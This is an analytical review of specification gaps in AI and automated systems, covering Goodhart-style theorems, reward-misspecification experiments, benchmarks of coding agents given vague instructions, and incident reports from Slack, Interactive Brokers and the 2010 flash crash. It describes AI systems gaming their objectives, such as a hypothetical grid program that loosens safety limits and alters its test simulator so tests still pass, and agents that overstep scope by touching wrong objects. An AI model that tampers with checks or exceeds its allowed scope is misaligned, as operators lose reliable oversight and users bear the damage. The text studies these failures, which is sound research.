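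For rare conditions, the dependence between an option's visible gains and its hidden losses probably matters more than the shape of the tail. The tails in these theorems describe the distribution across the options a system can choose, not across days. If an option's hidden loss on rare days were unrelated to its visible gains, choosing the option with the largest visible gain would still be good on average. The problem arises when the best-scoring options are also the most exposed. A shared budget creates that link, because every server the program rents out is one fewer in reserve. Very large losses then make the mistake worse. None of these papers measured the tails of errors in a self-managing system's objective.

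Capping rewards removes their heavy tail but can create a new gap in the objective. Kwa and colleagues mention a share-trading agent whose designers cap its gains and losses at a fixed amount. Once a loss reaches the cap, the agent has no reason to keep it from becoming ruinous.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

A designer might try to avoid dangerous omissions by including everything that matters in the objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated a lower bound on the information this requires. Their theorem applies to objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them, and to a system capable enough to find the best available policy for its proxy.

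They compare two ways of being uninformed. A robot with random settings falls over and does little harm. A highly capable robot that maximises a random objective may rearrange the world in pursuit of it. They set a safety threshold between these two levels and call anything below it catastrophic. To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true preferences. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary objective would lead to. The number p is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable system could bring a particular outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

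Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/p as a contingency plan. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be unavailable, so the objective has to identify a second, a third, and so on. On average, the system goes through 1/p of them before it finds one it can reach.

How hard the minimum is to meet depends on the values. If the maximum utility is 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01 (including the small allowance for variance in the theorem), then D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which any designer could supply. With p at one in a trillion, it is nearly 300 gigabytes. For a program that writes and runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues guess that specifying one outcome would take terabytes and that the plan would contain millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody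 has measured these quantities for a real system.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People don't specify objectives like that, because someone who dislikes one blackout dislikes them all. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the minimum would stay large, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are available together or not at all. That is doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on", because a capable operator can almost always find some way to keep it on. For such a group p would be close to 1, and the contingency plan would shrink to almost nothing. The argument therefore depends on whether designers can describe broad groups of safe outcomes accurately enough for a machine to use.

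Marklund and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical utility company that uses a program to maintain the software for its electricity grid. The company scores the program on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The program loosens the limits, which makes outages less frequent, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now runs better on ordinary days, but the company has lost its protection against a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer could easily rule out this failure after identifying it, but they consider it difficult to list all such failures beforehand.

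Goldilocks' Law, proved in the same paper, is more hopeful. However few bits the designer supplies, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation will do better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. This supports the idea that weak optimisation can be useful, but engineers can't use it to work out how much optimisation is too much.

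### Systems that fall short of their objectives

All these theorems describe systems that optimise their proxies well, and real systems do so imperfectly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model which really does satisfy its stated objective. They use a standard breakdown of the shortfall between the trained model and the best possible one:

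shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent every possible behaviour, estimation error because training uses a limited sample of the situations the model will meet, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero. Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none of them is.

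Some of these errors are harmless, as when a program optimises weakly, stops short of the best proxy score and leaves part of a reserve untouched. But the errors also create a second gap, between the stated objective and what the system does, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make a proxy harmful, and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default. The first claim is sound wherever the true goal cannot be written down. The second is a judgement, because the results they rely on hold for particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge, and it is an open question which family applies to a real system. For the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, the evidence leaned towards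 light tails, though probably without the independence that would make them safe.

Of the three errors, estimation error is the most relevant to rare conditions. Suppose the designers of a learning system include the full cost of a surge in its objective. If surges are as rare as in the earlier example, one year of training records will probably contain none. The system then learns from data in which the reserve never brought any benefit, and it may release the reserve just as it would if the objective omitted the surge.

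## Experiments with deliberately incomplete objectives and instructions

An experimenter can create a specification gap on purpose by leaving something out of an objective or instruction, then watch what the system does. Such experiments use real learning systems instead of the ideal optimisers in the theorems.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, worked with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. For each experiment they wrote two reward functions. The true reward represented the intended objective. The agent learned only from the proxy reward, and the researchers then scored its behaviour with the true one. They used four simulated environments:

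- Traffic: the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one.
- Epidemic: each day the agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
- Blood sugar: every five minutes the agent chooses an insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes, using noisy readings from the past four hours.
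- Riverraid: the agent plays an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

The researchers wrote nine proxies and sorted them into three types. A proxy with wrong weights counts everything the true reward counts, but in the wrong proportions. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed to represent short journeys. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over only part of the relevant time or space. The last column of this table shows how giving the agents larger neural networks affected true reward.

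| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No fall |
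| Epidemic | Political cost does not count | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No fall |
| Blood sugar | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Fall, but not sudden |

### The car that would not merge

In the best-known of these experiments, self-driving cars must merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can without getting too close to the car in front. The agent observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward is higher for short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces journey time with average speed.

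Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway then flowed freely, and the average speed rose because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. The average journey time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Average speed and average journey time can both rise when a car stops on the ramp, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten cars on a 3-kilometre stretch of highway and an eleventh on the ramp. If the eleventh car merges, all eleven travel at 25 metres a second and take 120 seconds. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 metres a second and take 100 seconds. The average speed rises from 25 to 300/11 = 27.3 metres a second. If the simulation ends after 600 seconds and records that as the stopped car's journey time, the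 average journey time also rises, from 120 to 1,600/11 = 145 seconds. The stopped car lowers the average speed by only one eleventh, from 30 to 27.3, but the average journey time keeps rising for as long as the car waits.

### Why wrong scope resembles an omitted case

The car on the ramp shows the wrong concept, since everywhere on the road average speed was a poor measure of what passengers wanted. An objective with the wrong scope is closer to one that omits a case, because its measurement is sound wherever it applies. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a city monitors speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road would cost too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A proxy built from ordinary days is restricted in time as the city's is restricted in place.

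The definition covers time as well as space, but the only scope proxy in the experiments was spatial. An unmonitored street is jammed every day, so anyone who goes to look will find the congestion, whereas a failure that occurs only at New Year can't be observed in July. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can do well inside a measured region while true reward falls, but it doesn't test how long such a fall could stay hidden.

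True reward fell with the one scope proxy, three of the four concept proxies and one of the four weight proxies. Wrong weights may therefore be the mildest fault, but nine proxies chosen by the experimenters are too few to establish this. The types also overlap. The epidemic proxy that ignores political cost counts as a wrong concept in this scheme, but it just as clearly leaves out a quantity.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

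Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of their networks, which differed by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward. Proxy reward rose in these experiments, which suggests that the larger agents had learned the proxy better rather than simply failing to learn.

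The researchers also made agents more capable in three other ways. In the traffic experiment, finer control of acceleration left proxy reward about the same but reduced true reward. More testing of the population, which gave the epidemic agent better information, slightly reduced true reward. Longer training in Riverraid first raised true reward and then lowered it, much as in the simulated recommendation site of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. This Riverraid experiment used the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, with which larger networks had done no harm. "No fall" in the table therefore applies only to larger networks, not to other increases in capability.

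In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped sharply when the network reached some threshold size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as stopping on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and conclude that extrapolating from smaller agents will not catch every failure. If an organisation upgrades the optimiser in a self-managing system but leaves its objective alone, a gap that did no harm for years could become harmful, with no change to the objective for anyone to review.

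A high correlation between proxy and true reward gave limited protection. The researchers measured the correlation over 30 runs, once for agents early in training and once for the agents with the highest proxy reward. It was lower for the second group but usually still high, and true reward could fall even when the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was negative only in the merging experiment with average speed. If a proxy tracks what the owners want for a year, an operator can be reassured about the system's behaviour in that year, but much less about behaviour it has yet to discover.

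One proxy rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. Larger agents shot less, but by luck their true reward still rose, because they flew better and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without shooting.

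The falls in true reward depend on how the experimenters defined true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules may be unpopular when hospitals are still quiet, but many public-health officials would call it a success. In the blood-sugar simulation, the larger agent reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found the safer treatment more expensive, so each visit it avoided must have taken more than about 4,200 extra units. The added expense is a real loss for a patient who cannot afford the insulin, but it is a different kind of failure from a car never leaving the ramp.

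The team also tested whether a program could detect the harmful agents without access to the true reward. The program compared each agent's choices with those of a trusted agent, usually one with a small network, whose behaviour people had already found acceptable. None of the three detectors tested on five groups of agents was reliable. On a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect, each scored below 60 per cent on at least one group. The detector that did best on the epidemic agents scored 88 per cent there but only 57 per cent on the agents with the scope proxy. The groups were small, with 10 to 23 agents each.

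### Vague instructions for agents that operate software

A language model that operates software usually gets its task in words rather than as a reward function, so the specification gap is whatever the instruction leaves out. The model works inside a harness, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents harmless but incomplete instructions for routine tasks in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert.

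They built 69 groups of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. For every group they wrote one complete instruction by hand and derived 31 others by substituting words in it. The instructions varied in three ways:

- How clearly they stated the intended action, at four levels.
- How precisely they identified the object to act on, at four levels. The most precise gave a full and unique name, while the vaguest used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects.
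- Whether they placed the work on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread, at two levels.

Each task had 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, for 2,208 instructions in all. The files, the tools and the correct action were the same in every version of a task, so if an agent acted correctly in one version and wrongly in another, the wording was the only thing the experimenters had changed.

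The agents worked in isolated containers and could execute commands without asking for permission. After each run, a checking program compared the state of the system before and after. It recorded whether the agent had performed the intended action, whether it had touched a wrong object, and whether it had gone beyond the necessary scope, for example by using a broader command than the task required. An agent oversteps if it touches a wrong object, exceeds the scope or does both. Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, in five combinations:

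| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

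The abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs cross at least one boundary, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent, which is still higher than the share of safe successes for every combination.

Vagueness about which object to act on did the most harm. In the pooled results from all five combinations, agents acted in 70.9 per cent of runs when the instruction fully named the object and in 59.5 per cent when the description was vaguest. Among runs in which they acted, safe successes fell from 67.9 to 8.6 per cent. These figures imply that agents overstepped in about 23 per cent of all runs with a fully named object and about 54 per cent with the vaguest description. Vagueness about the action itself did less harm, reducing safe successes from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent of runs in which agents acted.

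Warnings about the consequences had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or production one. A careful employee unsure which database to delete would presumably hesitate longer if one held live customer data.

The results also varied by the part of the system involved. In the seven areas outside live operations, agents exceeded the intended scope in between 14.4 per cent of runs (organising work) and 37.6 per cent (software dependencies). The rate was higher for the live controls that a self-managing system uses to add servers or redirect users. It was 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic controls and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring controls. Only 12.6 per cent of runs in the last area were safe successes. A run that exceeds the scope cannot also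 be a safe success, so agents must have acted in at least 89.8 per cent of runs there, far above their average.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. A task that deletes one branch of code affects one object, whereas a change to a routing rule or a quota can affect everything that depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary shared controls independently. Tasks about capacity also differ from tasks about code branches in many other ways, including how narrowly the checking program defines the minimum scope. The comparison between areas therefore supports only an association, whereas the wording experiment supports a causal claim. The 77.2 per cent figure also comes from few tasks (the paper gives the number of task groups as seven in one place and three in another), and the researchers advise treating it as a trend.

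### When an agent asks

A good way to handle an incomplete instruction is to ask the person who gave it. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 per cent of runs inside the Codex harness but in only 10.5 per cent inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Since the model was the same, the harness must account for the difference. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the Codex harness makes asking more natural by offering an explicit tool for it, but they did not test this by adding such a tool to one harness and changing nothing else.

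They recommend a harness that makes asking easy, but their own figures suggest that this may not be enough to reduce mistakes. The model asked three times as many questions in Codex as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped in about the same share of runs (32.6 per cent in Codex and 32.2 per cent in OpenCode). Safe successes were less common in Codex, at 15.5 per cent compared with 25.3 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, the extra questions came with fewer safe actions and fewer dry runs, but not with fewer mistakes. Some of those questions would have led to a correct action once a user had answered.

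The choice of model mattered more. In OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 per cent. A language model classified the runs in which an agent had not acted, and its labels matched those of a human judge in 85 of 100 cases. The human judge could not classify seven of the other 15 either.

Agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, but not steadily more often as the action became vaguer or the possible damage greater. In the Claude Code harness, for example, Haiku's rate of asking across the four levels of vagueness about the action was 30.2, 33.9, 63.1 and 49.6 per cent. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unidentified object raises an obvious question, since the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a vague action raises no question as definite.

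If that is right, agents are likely to ask few questions about omitted cases. Someone who tells an agent to renew a certificate for "the same day next year" has identified both the action and the object. On 29 February the instruction is still incomplete, because the next year has no such date, but the agent sees no list of candidates on the screen that would prompt a question. The benchmark did not include such conditions, and ambiguity about time, environment and policy is left to future work. The experiments also covered only three models, two of them small versions, so newer and larger ones may behave differently.

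### Finding conditions that somebody deleted

An agent has to notice that a condition is missing before it can ask about it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with SpecGAP, a benchmark of 100 software projects, each with a detailed task document and working code. The researchers deleted 484 conditions from these documents.

The researchers looked for conditions whose absence would leave a reader with an important choice to make. In one example, the document no longer states how to score unanswered questions in a test of several models, and the choice of rule can reverse the models' ranking. A language model helped to select conditions and quote every sentence that stated them. The researchers then deleted only those sentences, without rewriting anything. They checked that the rest of the document still made sense and did not reveal the missing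 condition, and they revised or dropped any condition that failed. They also traced each condition to the lines of code that implement it. Two human reviewers agreed on 447 of the 484 results.

Eight language models then read the shortened documents and searched the code for important rules that the documents did not mention. They were reviewers of finished software, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have built from the incomplete document. Sun and colleagues scored the answers with a formula that penalises both missed conditions and false findings:

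score = 2w / (findings + deleted conditions)

where w is the number of correct matches, with half credit for partial ones. Without special help, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.49 for Kimi K3. With a method that the researchers designed to organise the code into linked pieces of evidence, the range was 0.22 to 0.56.

These scores do not show what share of the deleted conditions a model noticed. On a project with five deleted conditions, a model could score about 0.49 by reporting the equivalent of 1.6 of them and nothing else, or by reporting all five along with ten findings that match none of them. The difference would matter a great deal to a company using such a reviewer.

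A simpler test asked three of the models only whether a case contained something a user ought to know about. Of 50 cases with an important omission, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 32, GLM-5.3 flagged 35 and Kimi K3 flagged 38. Of 50 cases without one, they wrongly flagged 14, 12 and 11 respectively. If only one document in twenty had an important omission, rather than half as in this test, GLM-5.3 would give about 35 correct warnings and 228 false ones per thousand documents at the same rates, so 13 per cent of its warnings would be right.

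Once a model had found a missing condition, it was usually good at asking about it. Five of the eight models scored above 0.78 out of 1 for the usefulness of their questions. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that agents ask when they can see what is unresolved. All eight models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set low, and they might do better with more.

SpecGAP is easier in one important respect than finding a case that a system's designers never considered. A programmer had already thought of every deleted condition and written code for it, so the models could find it by comparing the code with the document. A condition that the designers never considered is in neither the document nor the code, so comparing them would not reveal it.

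### Common sense and the search for shortcuts

A person who receives an incomplete instruction often knows what it was meant to include. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that software agents lack a reliable equivalent of this knowledge and search much harder than people do, so they find omissions that people would quietly fill in.

An evaluator, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects a program by checking it against written requirements under assumed conditions. A requirement gap exists when the requirements leave out something people want, and a model gap exists when the assumed conditions differ from those the program will meet. The ticket agency's rule had both gaps, because it left out the buyers and assumed that idle processors meant an idle website.

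An agent can write and test a great many versions of a program against fixed requirements and tests, and it learns more about what the evaluator accepts from each error message or benchmark score. If an omission lets an unwanted program score better, a long enough search may find that program, even if the agent has no wish to deceive. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that human programmers "may be less susceptible" because, although they test against the same evaluator, they also draw on experience, knowledge of the organisation and a sense of what such programs are for.

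The best example comes from the group's own earlier work on a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent had to make one faster. Its version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program kept only the number it needed to regenerate them. The requirements did not include keeping whatever users put in the store. Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to write this down and expect that few people would.

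The second example concerns a type of AI model that divides its work among many sub-networks, known as experts. A program tried to improve a measure of how evenly the work was spread, and succeeded by sending no work to some of the experts. Like the agent that left its car on the ramp, it improved an average by leaving out a few.

The paper is a position paper and contains no experiment of its own. Its two examples show that a search can find this kind of shortcut, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose them to illustrate failure. The examples also don't show that people would do better, because no programmers received the same requirements and tests. A competent engineer probably wouldn't propose a database that stores nothing, but might delete the wrong database. Some of the incidents behind the benchmark of Ji and colleagues, such as the deletion of GitLab's production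 database in 2017, happened long before language models could run commands.

The agents in that benchmark also failed in a different way, by guessing what their instructions left out. An agent that deletes the wrong branch gets no higher score for it and has not searched through thousands of alternatives. Krentsel and colleagues treat invented requirements and assumptions as a separate problem, which they call hallucination, and their explanation based on search does not cover it. Better tests might remove the reward for a shortcut, but an agent would still not know which branch the user meant.

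They argue that more automated reviewers may not help either if all of them read the same incomplete requirements and tests. The SpecGAP reviewers made their findings because they had the code as a second source of information. To find an omitted case, reviewers would need a second source such as a calendar or an incident log.

Both of the group's examples would fail almost at once in real use, since the first customer to store an unpredictable value would get the wrong answer back. Krentsel and colleagues expect that as agents improve, they will resolve common, well-documented omissions by themselves, leaving mostly rare conditions, knowledge specific to one organisation and complicated interactions. For instance, a system might learn to handle the failure of single machines but not the failure of many at once because they share a component. This prediction is reasonable because examples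 of such simultaneous failures are scarce.

### Planted gaps and ordinary ones

Experimenters who create a gap in an objective or instruction themselves can establish cause and effect, which investigators seldom can after an accident. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of an instruction, so the wording caused the rise in overstepping from about 23 to 54 per cent of runs. Pan and colleagues kept the proxy the same while they enlarged the network, and the stopped car that produces the higher score is visible in the simulation.

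The same design prevents the experiments from measuring how common such gaps are. In the benchmark of vague instructions, only one wording in 32 is complete, because the researchers wanted to study incomplete ones. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 instructions a year. If 20 of them describe the object at the benchmark's vaguest level, the measured effect implies about 6 more cases of overstepping than if all 1,000 had named it. If 200 do, it implies about 63 more. Human approval of risky commands, which the benchmark switched off, would reduce both figures. The experiment measures the effect of each vague instruction, but the company has to check its own records to see how many it gives.

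The experiments are also too short to include rare conditions as an operator meets them. In the tests of detectors, the epidemic simulation ran for 200 one-day steps, which is less than a full year. Ji and colleagues restored the system to its original state before every run. This makes the comparison between wordings fair, but it also prevents the effects of one run from carrying over to the next. A program that releases one spare server a month would pass a test like this every time, because the experimenters would put the server back before the next run.

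## Incident reports on systems that allocate resources

When a rare condition causes trouble in a working system, the people responsible usually write a report. Unlike the experiments, such a report can establish that a rule which had worked for months or years failed on a particular date, by steps that someone can check against logs. It can also establish whether a record of the condition existed beforehand. One report is little evidence of how often this happens, because nobody writes up the days on which an incomplete rule worked. It is also weak evidence of what a different rule would have done, since the event happened only once. The author usually has a stake in the account, whether it is a company explaining itself to customers or a regulator justifying a penalty.

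The three cases here concern a messaging service that adds and removes servers, a broker whose software decides how much each customer may buy, and a program that spreads a large sale over time.

### Slack, 4 January 2021

Slack rents cloud servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its web tier, the servers that answer users' requests, grows and shrinks automatically based on processor use and the share of worker threads in use. Each thread handles one request at a time. Laura Nolan, the Slack engineer who wrote the company's report on the outage, calls processor use "almost universally a useful scaling metric". On ordinary days it is, because processor use rises and falls with user activity.

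This rule did not account for servers that have plenty of requests but are stuck waiting for the network. The network trouble came from a gap in another scaling rule, which Slack did not control. Slack's separate private networks connect through hubs called transit gateways, which AWS runs and is supposed to enlarge as traffic grows. Slack is quietest over the holidays. The first Monday back is one of its busiest days, because everyone returns at once and their apps download more than usual to replace out-of-date stored data. The gateways did not grow fast enough to handle this sudden increase.

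The surge was predictable from a calendar and the previous years' traffic, and Slack's own servers had coped with similar surges after every earlier holiday. The gateways' failure was harder to predict, because the record showed that traffic would jump but not that the gateways would fail to handle it. The earlier successes may even have made the surge seem like a problem that was already solved.

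On the morning of 4 January one gateway became overloaded and began to lose data. At 6.57 Pacific time, 1 per cent of messages were failing, compared with less than 0.001 per cent normally. Traffic rose slightly at seven o'clock, as it does every half hour when reminders and other automatic messages go out. The web servers' threads spent increasingly long waiting for replies, and Slack became unavailable. Processor use had dropped in the meantime, so the scaler removed servers, as the ticket agency's program had. This disconnected several engineers who had logged in to those servers to find the fault, and they then turned off the automatic removal.

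The other reading counted waiting threads as in use, so the scaler tried to add 1,200 servers between 7.01 and 7.15. New servers cannot take requests until an internal program called provision-service has configured and tested them. That program was using the same slow network, and preparing so many servers at once made it hit Linux's limit on open files and exceed an AWS quota. Unfinished servers counted toward the web tier's maximum size, and they accumulated until the tier reached it.

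The engineers couldn't use their usual dashboards, because these reached their databases through the same gateways. They got provision-service running again at about 8.15 and had enough working servers an hour later. Slack's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, also helped. They normally avoid any server that fails a health check, but they send requests to all servers when many fail at once. AWS staff manually increased the gateways' capacity, and by 10.40 the network was back to normal.

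The misread signal probably did not cause the outage. Slack describes the removal of servers as moderate, and the data loss and the seven o'clock peak would likely have overwhelmed the web tier anyway. But the scaler cut capacity when Slack had none to spare, and it interrupted the people looking for the cause. The thread reading led the scaler to reverse the mistake within minutes, while the agency's program had nothing that could correct a mistake that quickly. Adding servers was the right response, because Slack needed more of them than usual while the network was slow, but the scaler added them faster than provision-service could handle.

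AWS promised to review how its gateways respond to sudden increases in traffic. Slack planned to move its dashboards next to their databases, to test provision-service regularly under heavy load, and to review its scaling and health-check settings. It also set a reminder to ask AWS for larger gateways at the end of the next holiday season. The reminder takes almost no effort and handles the known date well if somebody acts on it. It doesn't help with a similar increase on another date, when the outcome would depend on what AWS changed.

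In Slack's account, one component after another reached a limit. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage*, a commentary by an outside engineer, points out that the account contains no new bug, mistaken configuration change or corrupted data. The commentary relies entirely on Slack's report, so it offers a useful interpretation but no independent evidence. The report is unusually frank, but Slack chose what to publish about its own failure, and the report lists planned repairs without showing whether they worked.

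### Interactive Brokers, 20 April 2020

A futures contract for crude oil commits the buyer to take oil at an agreed price on a later date. Traders who do not want the oil sell the contract before it expires. The main American contract covers 1,000 barrels, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma. Customers of Interactive Brokers held related contracts that pay out in cash at the main contract's price.

Two of the firm's rules matter here. Its price feed passed market prices to customers and to other parts of the system, and rejected prices that looked like errors. Its margin system decided whether a customer had enough money to open a position. For one of the contracts, the system calculated the required deposit, or margin, as

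margin = the smaller of (price × quantity) and the firm's own requirement

On 20 April the firm's requirement was $8,462.50 per contract. The formula would be harmless if prices could never fall below zero, because someone who buys a contract for $2,000 could then lose at most $2,000.

Neither rule covered prices below zero. Oil prices can fall that low when buyers have nowhere to store the oil. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic had cut demand, and the storage tanks at Cushing were nearly full. A trader who still held a contract at expiry would have to take delivery, and might prefer to pay somebody else to accept it.

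The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, set out the warnings in the order that settled its case against the firm, the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021). CME Group, the company that runs the exchange, had issued notices about negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April. An interim report by the regulator's staff, the CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), adds a notice on 13 April and describes what they contained:

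- On 3 April, CME marked crude oil among the products that might trade at negative prices.
- On 8 April, it explained how it would switch to another formula for pricing options, because the usual one takes the logarithm of the price and a negative number has no real logarithm.
- On 13 and 15 April, it told firms about a test system in which they could try out negative prices.

An engineer could easily tell from these notices what to try. The negative prices for natural gas in Texas and electricity in Europe in 2019 were looser precedents. The oil contract itself had never traded below zero in the 37 years since it was listed.

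On 20 April the price fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m. Eastern time, and 22 minutes later it settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. Interactive Brokers' price feed rejected the negative prices, so customers could not see them, place orders at them, or enter orders to close their positions. The firm's system normally closes a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer covers the margin, but it depended on the same price data, so it overvalued the accounts and left the positions open.

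The margin fault began while the price was still positive. The required deposit for a 1,000-barrel contract started to shrink once oil fell below about $8.46 a barrel. At $2 a barrel, a customer with $8,462.50 could open four contracts instead of one. A customer who kept all four until settlement would lose $39,630 on each, or almost $159,000 in total. The CFTC found that the fault let customers open more than three times as many of these contracts as the usual requirement would have allowed.

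The CFTC ordered Interactive Brokers to pay $82.57 million in restitution and a $1.75 million penalty, reduced because the firm had cooperated and repaired its systems. The firm had already compensated 272 customers in full, at an average of about $304,000 each. The restitution only roughly measures what the gap cost. The firm paid eligible customers the difference between a settlement at zero and one at minus $37.63, but even with a working system they would have had to sell at some negative price, so many would have lost part of that sum anyway. The firm also compensated only customers who had logged in to their accounts while prices were negative, so the total leaves out any losses by others.

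In Stump (2021), *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump Regarding Settlement with Interactive Brokers*, a CFTC commissioner agreed that the firm had failed to supervise its system diligently, but noted that it knew about the gap and was already changing its software. She added that oil futures had never gone negative and that nobody could be sure they would that April. For most of those 37 years, it was probably reasonable to leave the case out. After 3 April, the case was far more likely to arise within weeks, so handling it became urgent, and the firm had 17 days to finish the change.

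The repair took two more days, though the firm had been writing and testing the changes since before prices crashed. By 22 April customers would have been able to see and trade at negative prices, and the corrected margin rule applied from that day. The firm also stopped customers from opening new positions in cash-settled futures during the last five trading days.

Interactive Brokers accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, and the CFTC attributes some of the technical detail to the firm's own account. The dates of the notices are the most reliable part of the record because CME published the notices at the time.

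### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated together and published their account as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited text of the report's summary.

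At 2.32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". That percentage was not extreme, since programs that follow 20 per cent of the volume are common, according to *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (Lehalle, 2013).

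The rule uses volume as a stand-in for the number of willing buyers. This works on an ordinary day because a sale that is small compared with everyone else's trading does not move the price much. The rule does not account for a market with high volume but few buyers, in which traders pass the same contracts to each other.

The best record from before the event is another sale of at least this size that the fund company had made within the previous twelve months. It carried out that sale partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The company had therefore already used a more complete rule, although this does not prove that it understood the danger of the simpler one. There was also a warning on the day, since the value of waiting offers to buy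 E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30.

#### How volume fed on itself

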